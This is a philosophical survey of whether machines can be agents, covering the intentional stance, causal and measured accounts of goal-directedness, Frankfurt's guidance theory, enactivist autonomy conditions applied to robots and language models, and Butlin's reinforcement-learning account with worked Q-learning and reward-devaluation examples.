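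Two of their informal examples show what the method ignores. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. By contrast, the Go-playing program AlphaGo includes a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would consist largely of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. There is therefore a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards the network, even though it only reacts to the current position. For Davidson, it would also matter whether the network had any idea of what winning was.

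### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions had different effects on the world.

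Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it heads for only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it heads left, its chance is 0.3.

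An experimenter can change one probability at a time and let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese should start heading left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, it should also head left, in order to slide right. A mouse with a fixed habit of heading right would keep heading right in both cases.

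The same method can separate what an agent wants from what it uses as a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. The warehouse arm is not an agent by itself either. Once its settings are frozen, it will keep putting boxes on the belt even if the belt now crushes them. But the training process would have produced different movements if crushed boxes had earned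 no reward, so the arm and its training together count as an agent.

This is more convincing for the arm than for the thermostat. The thermostat's designers were already agents, so we learn nothing about the thermostat by including them. The arm's training program, however, finds new movements that no engineer chose. Even so, the definition assigns agency to the training, which ended before the arm went to work. That is an odd answer to the question of whether the arm acts when it lifts a box.

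The ticket buyer's settings are frozen too, but it may pass the test without retraining. Suppose we tell it that a faulty website has swapped its buttons, so that "Cancel" now books the seat. If it presses "Cancel", it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. Whether a system passes depends on what we count as making it aware of a change. An engineer could get the hospital cart to choose another plan by editing its record of what the plan achieves, but it is hard to say whether she would be informing the cart or reprogramming it.

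The result also depends on which features we include in the model. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a component called the critic estimates the reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses actions the critic rates highly. In a detailed model, the method finds two agents: the critic, which pursues accurate estimates, and the actor, which pursues high ratings. In a coarser model, it finds a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. Like Floridi and Sanders, they accept that what we find depends on how we describe the system, but they can at least test each description by experiment.

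*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on their definition and leaves conscious experience aside.

### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

Kenton's definition gives only a yes or a no. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming that the system is good at reaching the goal, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve each possible level of success. The score comes from whichever of these best predicts the actual behaviour.

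Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives its behaviour an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would also score 0.69, because always running away is equally unlikely to be an accident.

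MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a small simulated world where the aim is to reach a target without going over a cliff. When they made the target larger, even the best possible behaviour scored lower for that goal, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of aiming at it. They therefore describe their measure as the evidence that behaviour provides for a goal, and warn that a system may have a goal but show little evidence of it.

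It can also be too easy to find goals with this measure. Any program with a fixed response to each input counts as perfectly directed at producing those responses, so measuring a language model's goals by the text it produces would tell us very little. For the ticket buyer, we should look at the bookings and prices instead of the words. Even then, a goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may not predict it in another. If boxes always arrive on a red mark, we cannot tell whether the warehouse arm is directed at boxes or at red marks until someone separates the two. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton's, or a better understanding of what goes on inside a network, might help with this.

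### What people see in moving triangles

People usually decide that something has a goal without running such experiments. Heider and Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with an opening, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people who chased, fought or hid from one another.

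Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 empirical studies and found that people generally attribute mental states more readily to robots than to computers, and most readily to humans. How readily people attribute them to robots depends partly on the person's age and motivation, and partly on how the robot looks and behaves. The evidence also conflicts, because what people report does not always match their non-verbal behaviour or brain activity.

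List notes that research suggests the public generally does not think AI systems have free will. Someone may therefore readily say that a robot is looking for its charger, yet deny that it has any choice about doing so.

It can be correct to say that one triangle in a film chases another, because "chases" summarises a complicated path efficiently, which is Dennett's criterion for a real pattern. But it would be wrong to infer that the triangle has a goal. If we could put a wall in its way, the triangle would not go round it, because the filmmakers fixed its path in advance.

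This weakens any argument for machine agency that relies on how natural it is to say that the humanoid is trying to reach the shelf, since we would expect people to say so whether or not it had a goal. The usual objection to broad accounts, that they absurdly make a thermostat an agent, also relies on intuition. One might defend that intuition by saying that people tend to see too much agency, so we should trust them when they see none. But the thermostat is a plain box on a wall, without a face or a moving body, and that may be why we don't see it as an agent.

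We can reduce this problem by comparing machines that differ in only one respect. For example, engineers could install the humanoid's planner and controller in a plain one-armed trolley that puts the watering can on the same shelf and corrects the same mistakes. If we no longer feel that anything is trying to reach the shelf, our intuition about the humanoid depended on its shape. If we feel the same about both machines but would change our minds if we learned that the trolley was only replaying a recording, our intuition at least depends on something that could matter to agency.

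## Whole-organism control and self-maintenance as conditions for acting

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening. On his view, readiness to correct the movement tells us more about whether something is acting than any beliefs and desires that came beforehand. A trolley that only replays recorded movements lacks this readiness, since it will not correct its course if someone moves a shelf. Guidance is a weaker requirement than intention, since a spider can guide its legs, but a stronger one than interaction, since a falling stone guides nothing. Frankfurt said little about what makes the guidance the agent's own, and later writers have given quite different answers.

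### Guidance and the spider

Frankfurt starts from purposive behaviour, which adjusts to compensate for disturbances. The adjustment must have a different explanation from the disturbance. If a rock falls into a stream, the rock and gravity explain both the blockage and the water's new path, so the stream's behaviour is not purposive. If the edge of a rug turns the docking vacuum aside, the vacuum's sensor and program, rather than the rug, explain the correction.

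The adjustments need not occur. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver who lets his car coast downhill and never intervenes, because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. He is still guiding the car, since he is ready to intervene and could do so.

However, not everything purposive is an action. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, but a mechanism inside her, not the person herself, guides the change. For Frankfurt, a purposive movement is therefore an action only if the agent guides it. A spider moves its legs when it walks, but if a boy ties strings to the legs and moves them in the same pattern, the movements merely happen to the spider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the walking spider's movements have a purpose for the spider. Frankfurt thought the same contrast holds between raising an arm and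 having it raised, so we cannot explain the contrast by a faculty that spiders lack. If he is right, the narrow account is based on a feature of human action that not all action shares.

Di Nucci also uses guidance against Davidson's account of human action. Neither the climber whose hands loosen nor the man whose shot stampedes the pigs controls what happens, and Di Nucci thinks this is why we hesitate to call the results intentional. He accepts that people have intentions and that these matter to what they do, but admits that a full theory would still have to show that guidance is enough for action. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds the existing versions of the theory problematic and recommends Anscombe's approach because it takes Frankfurt's other claim seriously, that actions and mere movements are inherently different.

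A person guides the movements of her hand but not those of her pupils, so we can contrast the two. When the vacuum docks, a mechanism compares signals and turns the wheels, and there may be nothing else in the robot to contrast it with. Frankfurt's theory gives us no way to decide whether the mechanism's guidance is the vacuum's own or whether there is guidance without an agent.

### The whole animal

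Tyler Burge's "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009) treats action as coordinated behaviour by a whole organism that issues from the organism's central capacities for behaviour, not just from one of its subsystems. A paramecium, a single cell covered in tiny hairs, swims by beating the hairs in a coordinated pattern. Burge counts the swimming as action, although he does not think the paramecium perceives anything or represents a goal. Digestion is useful to an animal, but it is not an action because it goes on in a part of the animal and is not something the whole animal does. The same is true of the widening of a pupil. Swimming can also go well or badly by a natural standard, which is set by what swimming does for the organism and which the organism need not understand.

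The vacuum's docking looks like behaviour of the whole robot because one program coordinates the wheels, brushes and sensor. A fan cooling the motor would be more like digestion. But Burge takes his standards from the lives of organisms, whereas the vacuum's functions come from its manufacturer. We also need to know what makes a robot a whole rather than a collection of parts in a case.

Helen Steward sets more demanding conditions for agency in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). On her account, an agent has a body that it can move, some form of subjectivity, and simple intentional states such as wanting or perceiving. It also settles whether some of its body's movements happen. (Longin gives a similar list when he mentions animal agency as another possible kind of agency for artificial systems.) Settling requires that whether the movement will occur remains open until the animal acts. A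 spider that walks could have stayed where it was, and whether it walks is up to the spider.

No one has reason to believe that the docking vacuum has subjectivity, and its program and battery determine when it turns for the dock. List argues that a deterministic machine has alternatives at a coarser level of description, but for Steward this would not show that the ticket buyer acts, because the machine's exact state would already have settled what it books. Her view implies that if physics were deterministic, no person or animal would ever have acted. Steward accepts this. She is more confident that animals act than that determinism is true, so she takes animal action as evidence against determinism. Many philosophers doubt that observing an animal such as a spider could support such a strong conclusion about physics.

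### What a bacterium has

Burge and Steward begin with animals we already recognise as wholes, whereas Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, ask how a system becomes a whole. They note that existing definitions of an agent share the core idea that a system does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. From this they draw three conditions for agency.

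**Individuality.** An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. An observer can draw a boundary around almost anything, and might call a table, a pen and a lamp a "workplace". The parts of a clock are joined together, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on the people who use it to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent's boundary needed an observer, the observer's boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. A bacterium avoids this regress because it makes its own boundary. Its metabolism produces the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals the metabolism needs to continue.

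The regress argument shows only that some individuals must exist independently of any observer. Those individuals might be the living observers, who could then pick out other agents that do not define themselves.

**Interactional asymmetry.** An agent must be the source of its activity. One might take this to mean that it supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Or one might look for statistical evidence that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings. Yet apart from a split second at the start, such measures would hardly distinguish someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle on a weaker notion, modulation, which means changing the conditions under which system and environment affect each other. In slightly simplified notation:

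dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p belongs to Q

The first two equations are symmetrical, like Beer's. S and E stand for the states of the agent and the environment, and Q for the conditions on their interaction. In the third, the agent's state changes some of these conditions, p, for a limited time. Before a dive, for example, the diver and the solid ground act on each other. Then she tenses her muscles and pushes off, and she now interacts with her surroundings under the conditions of free fall. The environment does not normally change the conditions in this way, though it may by accident.

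**Normativity.** The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they are not her actions. Barandiaran and colleagues say this is because the tremors follow no norm of hers. An agent can fail at what it is doing, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The standard by which the agent fails must be its own, not just an observer's. A bacterium's standard comes from what it needs to stay alive, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it regardless of what an observer thinks.

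Barandiaran and colleagues show how the conditions work together with five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Is the norm its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
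| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They then describe a kind of organisation that would produce all three features. A system is an agent for a particular interaction with its environment if it meets two requirements:

- **It is autonomous.** It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other. Cut off from the network, each would tend to run down. The whole network also depends on conditions outside it.
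- **It modulates the interaction adaptively.** It changes the conditions of the interaction in a way that helps to maintain some of the processes that make it up.

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a moment, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction. If the concentration of sugar has been rising, it tumbles less often, so over time it drifts towards the sugar. It receives only a succession of stronger and weaker signals, with no map of the sugar or information about its own position. The sugar it absorbs keeps its metabolism going, and the metabolism rebuilds the parts it swims with.

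The adaptive requirement explains why a candle flame is not an agent. In *I Act Therefore I Live*, Tomczyk (2024) points out that a flame also seems to maintain itself, since its heat melts the wax that fuels it. But when a draught is about to put it out, the flame does nothing to keep itself burning. Tomczyk reports Di Paolo's view that a system can maintain itself without being adaptive, and that only an adaptive system is an agent.

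The choice of bacterium also matters, because one that swam towards a chemical signal regardless of its internal condition would be a much weaker example. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* will swim towards chemicals that resemble sugars but cannot feed it, rather like the vacuum driving up to a dock that cannot charge it. Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, so its internal condition affects how it responds to the signal.

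### Do all AI systems meet the conditions?

Longin's argument for a graded account depends on his claim that every AI system, whether designed, learned or hybrid, meets all three conditions. He notes that Barandiaran and colleagues are sceptical about applying their conditions to machines but does not discuss their reasons.

On individuality, he first says that an observer can distinguish an AI system from its environment by its hardware or software, but he has already explained, correctly, that the condition must not rest on an observer's judgment. He then argues that a system programmed to interact with its environment must be able to distinguish itself from that environment. The docking vacuum is a counterexample, since its program responds to a voltage and an infrared signal without distinguishing the robot from the room. A more advanced robot may well keep track of where its limbs end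 and the table begins, but representing a boundary is different from producing one.

The vacuum's plastic case is a real boundary, which keeps dust out of the motor whether or not anyone is watching, but a stone also has a real surface. Barandiaran and colleagues require the system's own activity to maintain the boundary, and the case would be just as solid if the robot were never switched on. Tomczyk similarly observes that designers always determine where an artificial system ends. It is hard to say even where the ticket buyer ends, because the model runs on servers that may be handling many other requests at the same time, while a separate program runs the loop and keeps the log.

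On interactional asymmetry, Longin considers only whether AI systems expend energy and whether they have a statistically significant effect on their surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues reject both readings as inadequate. But they are not entirely consistent, since they say that the tremors and the bacterium's swimming both meet this condition because the system is the "energetic and dynamic source" of the movements.

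The vacuum does better if we define asymmetry as modulation. When its voltage falls, it stops the brushes and begins to follow a signal it previously ignored, which changes how it and the room affect each other. One could object that the first equation already covers this, if we count the vacuum's mode as part of its state S. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the choice between a change of conditions and an ordinary change of state is often up to the modeller. A more serious obstacle is their requirement, in a footnote, that the modulation come from the system as a whole and not from a subsystem that works as a central controller with a fixed norm. The vacuum's program is such a subsystem. But they leave open how to treat an animal's reflexes, which may work independently of the rest of the animal and still be adaptive. Asymmetry is therefore the condition on which Longin's case is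 strongest.

Longin's case is weakest on normativity. He says all AI systems trivially meet this condition because engineers program them to reduce errors, maximise reward or carry out some function. But Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a system that only optimises "according to an externally fixed function" should not even serve as a model of agency, so Longin has replaced their condition with a much easier one. Under the original condition, his account no longer includes all AI systems and is much narrower than he needs.

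### Can a programmed goal be the robot's own?

The easier condition might still be the better one, because people get many of their norms from parents and teachers. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a social norm can start outside an individual, as long as she internalises it, acts on it, and is affected by whether she succeeds or fails. So we cannot dismiss the warehouse arm's goal merely because an engineer chose it.

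For a robot arm to act, success and failure have to matter to it in some way. During training, dropping a box changes what the arm does later, but it doesn't threaten anything that keeps the arm going. After training, a dropped box changes nothing in the arm. If engineers reversed the reward so that the arm earned it by knocking boxes off the belt, the arm would learn to do that instead and be no worse off. A bacterium needs food to stay alive, so no similar change could make starvation good for it.

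The company would scrap an arm that kept dropping boxes, so the arm's survival does depend on its success, but only because of the company's purposes. The company responds to the threat, and nothing the arm does is sensitive to the danger of being scrapped.

It is less clear that survival explains norms in living things. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn and dies soon afterwards. If its norms came only from the conditions of its own survival, the journey would be a mistake. Barandiaran and colleagues can say that norms also arise at other levels, including habits and social life, and that metabolism is only the simplest, but then they need an equally exact account of the norms at those levels. Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* identifies a "problematic ambiguity" in how enactive theory defines value and normativity. Such an ambiguity would also make it hard to say whether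 a robot has norms of its own, since that depends on what having them consists in.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to large language models. They conclude that the models fail individuality and normativity and partly fail interactional asymmetry. They acknowledge that this verdict depends on one's theory of mind. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, they say, we can comfortably count these models as agents.

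They deny that a language model is an individual because it does not produce or maintain itself, and its activity does not directly affect it. It is also unclear which part would be the individual. The text passing through is only an input, the trained network is a set of operations that transform that text, and the hardware works the same way whatever it computes.

They also argue that a model lacks norms of its own, because it is in no danger of falling apart if it fails, and its training reduces an error that other people have defined. As evidence, they say that a model can often identify its mistakes when asked, but never "realizes" them without a prompt. This evidence is weak, because models that reason at length often stop and correct an earlier step without anyone asking. However, the objection that nothing is at stake for the model does not depend on how well it finds mistakes.

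Whether the asymmetry condition is met is less clear. A model on its own responds to a prompt and then stops. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and carries out his plans by relying on notes to himself. But when engineers run the model in a loop with stored memories and tools, it is no longer entirely passive, because it can change the text that determines what it will do next. The ticket buyer therefore comes closer to meeting this condition than the model inside it would alone.

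Barandiaran and Almendros classify language models as interlocutor automata rather than agents. An automaton carries out complicated operations without human help but does not determine its own identity or norms. A language model can also hold a conversation, and it connects people to most of the text that people have digitised, so they describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". Its output is "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts that people wrote for their own purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. But the model itself has no purpose. When we talk to it, we imagine the missing partner, much as we might imagine an absent friend's replies, except that the model produces the words.

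They also distinguish operations, which machines carry out, from actions, which agents perform. A task is anything that can be done as either an operation or an action. Buying a cinema ticket is a task, so we can say that a ticket-buying program has completed it without saying that the program acted. This distinction is more useful than the comparison with a library, because a library does not buy anything. But it cannot support the claim that the program is not an agent, because we have to know whether the program is one before we can call its purchase an operation.

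The agent may sometimes include both the machine and its user. Barandiaran and Almendros coin the word "midtended" for writing with a program that keeps suggesting the next few words, which the writer accepts as what she meant to say. Tomczyk goes further and argues that a person and a machine together can meet all three conditions, because the living person maintains herself. Like van Lier's collaborative agent, this leaves open whether the program acts by itself.

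### Would a self-repairing robot act?

Some theorists hold that agency requires metabolism, which would exclude every robot built so far. In *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018), Anne Sophie Meincke accepts that these theorists have found important differences between organisms and robots, but thinks the requirement is too strong. They infer what agency could be from agency as we know it, and she finds no empirical or conceptual grounds for doing so. All the uncontroversial agents we know of metabolise, but they are also all made of cells and probably all share an ancestor, so we cannot tell from them which of these features agency requires.

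Defenders of the requirement can argue that metabolism explains why anything is good or bad for an organism, so they are not merely generalising from examples. But this explanation depends on what metabolism does, and something else might do the same. Barandiaran and colleagues agree with Meincke here. They regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, because a different organisation with similar properties would also suffice. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and grounds it in autonomous systems that are far from equilibrium. To be an agent, a robot would have to be such a system, whatever it was made of.

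The docking vacuum already has a small loop of this kind. Its battery powers the wheels, the wheels take it to the dock, and the dock recharges the battery. Each process would stop without the others, and docking helps to maintain them all, so the vacuum comes close to meeting the definition. The more important difference from a bacterium is that the vacuum's loop maintains very little. Its wheels, casing and circuits would still exist if the loop stopped, while a bacterium continually rebuilds almost everything it is made of. The vacuum will also work again if it runs out of power and its owner puts it on the dock, whereas a starved bacterium eventually falls apart. But the possibility of a restart cannot disqualify the vacuum, because some bacteria can turn into spores, lie dormant for years and then revive.

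Imagine a warehouse robot that charges itself, monitors the wear in its joints, and makes and fits replacement parts. It would still need electricity and raw materials from outside, but a bacterium also needs sugar that it did not make. The more of itself the robot rebuilt, the better its claim to be an individual. A worn joint would also be bad for the robot whether or not a programmer had said so. If its program made it lift boxes until its joints gave out, it would be failing by its own standard even while it met the company's.

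Barandiaran and colleagues define agency for a particular interaction with the environment, so a robot might be an agent when it recharges and repairs itself but not when it lifts boxes, even if people bought it for that work. Lifting boxes would count as action only if it helped to keep the robot going.

The same difficulty arises for people, since a woman who waves to a friend is not doing it to stay alive. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that a person is also a network of habits that sustain one another through use. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher writes philosophy partly to go on being one. A robot could perhaps have habits like this without a metabolism. Training makes the warehouse arm's successful movements more frequent, much as habits become more frequent. But it is the training program that strengthens them, and once the settings are frozen, a grip the arm has not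 used for a year works as well as ever. Engineers would have to build a robot whose skills depended on one another and faded without practice, and whose behavior kept those skills going. In 2009 Barandiaran and colleagues called this kind of autonomy an "almost unexplored avenue of research" and saw an opportunity in it for robotics.

An employer might not want such a robot, because it could adopt our goals as its own but could also come to prefer others. For this reason, Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that current language models' lack of autonomy may be a safety feature rather than a defect.

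## Learning, planning and acting for reasons

A robot without a metabolism might still act if acting depends on how its behaviour came about. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) sets aside theories designed for living things and argues that some artificial systems are agents because they have learned what their outputs lead to. He later argued that some of these systems also act for reasons.

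### Behaviour that learning explains

Butlin starts from the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird pecks about at random and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view, and learning connects that state with pecking. Dretske counts the bird's later pecking as action because it meets three conditions:

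1. An internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

The third condition is the most important. If the visual state had not been correlated with red pellets, pecking in that state would not have been rewarded and the connection would not have formed. So what the state indicates helps explain why it now causes pecking. Dretske is even willing to say that the bird believes there is a red pellet in front of it, though Davidson would require much more for belief.

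The docking vacuum fails the second condition because a programmer connected its low voltage with the turn towards the dock. Dretske's own example, the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, also fails it. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection must come from learning rather than evolution or design. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement without fully defending it, though he suggests that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew.

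Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, gives a fuller defence of the view that agency requires learning. He argues that an agent must control what it does, and that it does so only if the mechanism behind its behaviour is its own. A system comes to own a mechanism, on his account, by learning. He illustrates this with projective simulation, a learning program whose memory is a network of linked nodes. An input activates one node, the activation jumps from node to node at random, and the node where it stops determines the output. When an output succeeds, the links that led to it become more likely to be followed again.

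In one game, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first the program moves at random, whichever arrow is shown, but after enough rewards it nearly always blocks the attack. O'Brien's computer, which suppresses a desire 80 per cent of the time, also behaves unpredictably, but its odds never change. In projective simulation, the odds come to depend on which actions have been rewarded. Räz describes this as a gradual transfer of control from the designers to the program, and he does not require the program to have reasons.

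### Why an image classifier is not an agent

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, a program shows the network a picture, compares its answer with the correct label and adjusts its settings to make the correct answer more likely. Eventually some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", and training preserves this causal connection because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions. It performs a function, as a heart does, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

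AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the right output for each input. The warehouse arm learned by reinforcement learning, in which the feedback is only a number, the reward. The arm's outputs also affect its next input, whereas AlexNet's outputs don't affect which picture it gets next. A good choice for the arm, such as closing the gripper, may therefore bring no immediate reward but make a later one possible.

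The mathematics of reinforcement learning takes account of this. At each step the system is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and enters a new state. Its aim is to maximise the discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step adds only 0.81 to the sum. The action value Q(s, a) is the discounted sum that the system can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. The system starts with poor estimates of these values. In Q-learning, a common method, it corrects an estimate after each step in the direction of an error:

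error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state.

Suppose the arm has to grasp a box and then place it on the belt, and it earns a reward of 1 for placing the box but nothing for grasping it. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program adds half of each error to the old estimate. After the first success, the value of placing rises to 0.5. The value of grasping is still 0, because placing had no value yet when the arm grasped the box. On the second success, the error for grasping is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0, or 0.45, so its value rises to 0.225. With practice, the value of placing approaches 1 and the value of grasping approaches 0.9, even though grasping itself never earns a reward.

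Chai and Railton also regard learning from differences between expected and actual outcomes as part of agency. But AlexNet learns from its errors too. Butlin also requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. On his view, a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process that uses information about how outputs change later inputs and serves to improve some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

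This excludes several systems that look like agents. A robot programmed with a route through a maze takes useful steps, but it has not learned them. A planning program that finds the best route on a map supplied by its programmer has not learned either. A system that only learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. Räz's program seems to fail for the same reason, at least in the simple game, as long as its moves don't affect which arrow comes next.

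### A history that counts

For Floridi and Sanders, and for Kenton and colleagues, the arm is not an agent by itself once engineers have frozen its settings. Butlin's account gives the more natural verdict that the frozen arm still acts, because its movements still result from the right kind of learning.

A less welcome consequence of Butlin's emphasis on history is that two arms could move identically while only one of them acts. Engineers could make such a pair by recording everything the trained arm does and using supervised learning to make a second arm copy it. The first arm learned a grasp partly because it was useful, whereas the second learned it only because it was in the recordings. One could object that a child who learns to tie her shoes by copying her mother is surely acting. Butlin could answer that the child, unlike the second arm, also finds out what her movements achieve,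 and would give up a way of tying that kept coming undone.

On Butlin's account, whether a language model is an agent depends on how it was trained. A model trained only to predict the next word resembles AlexNet, since its guesses do not affect which text it sees next during training. Butlin concludes that such a model is not an agent, even when it later writes long texts in which each word becomes part of the next input. But if the developers of the ticket buyer had also trained it on whole errands and rewarded it only when the right ticket arrived, it could have learned to check the showing times because doing so led to better bookings. By Butlin's standard, it would then be an agent.

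Butlin connects this history with the idea that an agent can fail. Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts were selected for pumping. But an effect is not a function just because it helps a thing persist. In a well-known counterexample, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, yet poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in accepting both natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions. He adds that reinforcement learning gives the whole system a goal, because it preserves outputs for what they contribute over an episode. A dropped box is therefore a failure by a standard that comes from the arm's own past. However, it does not harm the arm, and Barandiaran and colleagues were looking for failures that harm the agent.

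### Looking ahead with a model

So far the arm has stored only how well each action tends to turn out. Engineers call this model-free control. In model-based control, the system also learns which states its actions lead to, and uses this information to compare possible futures before it moves. Butlin's example is an algorithm called R-Max, which keeps two tables. One records what state to expect after each action, and the other records the reward to expect in each state. The program then calculates the consequences of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, and takes the first step of the best one. This is forward search. It gives each action the value

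Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the learned probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, R(s′) is the reward in *s′*, and V(s′) is the value of the best continuation from *s′*. The sum runs over all possible next states.

Both kinds of control meet Butlin's conditions for minimal agency. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that systems which search ahead with a model can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. As Dung reports the argument, such a system represents facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals, and acts on them. The model-free arm stores only a high value for grasping, whereas the model-based arm also represents why grasping is good, since its table records that grasping leads to a state from which it can load the belt.

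*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of an agent. On that view, a purely model-free arm is not an agent. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, describe reinforcement learning in general as choosing actions in light of a predictive model of the world. That description blurs the distinction between model-based and model-free learning, because stored action values predict how much reward will follow without predicting what will happen.

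### When the reward becomes worthless

We can tell the two kinds of control apart by changing what an outcome is worth. Suppose the warehouse arm can pull either of two levers and then places whatever part comes out on the belt. Lever A releases a gearwheel with probability 0.8, and placing a gearwheel earns 10. Lever B releases a bracket with probability 0.9, and placing a bracket earns 6. If we ignore discounting, lever A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and lever B 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. After enough training, both kinds of arm pull lever A.

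The factory then stops using gearwheels. While the levers are out of reach, engineers give the arm a few gearwheels to place, and it receives no reward for them. When the levers return, the model-based arm combines its old information about the levers with the new value of a gearwheel. Lever A is now worth 0.8 × 0 = 0, so the arm immediately pulls lever B. The model-free arm has also learned that placing gearwheels is worthless, but its stored value for lever A is still 8. If it corrects a tenth of the error after each pull, the value falls to 7.2, 6.48, 5.83 and 5.25, so the arm pulls lever A four more times before it switches. It would never switch if its settings were frozen.

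| | Lever A before | Lever B before | Lever A after | Lever B after | First choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based arm | 8 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 | B |
| Model-free arm | 8 | 5.4 | 8 | 5.4 | A |

The test comes from a 1981 study of rats, Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then made one of the foods aversive by pairing it with illness. When the rats could press again, those that had developed an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than those that had developed an aversion to the other food. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned from pressing it that its food now disgusted them. Nor were they simply less active after being ill, since the other rats had been ill too. They must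 have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

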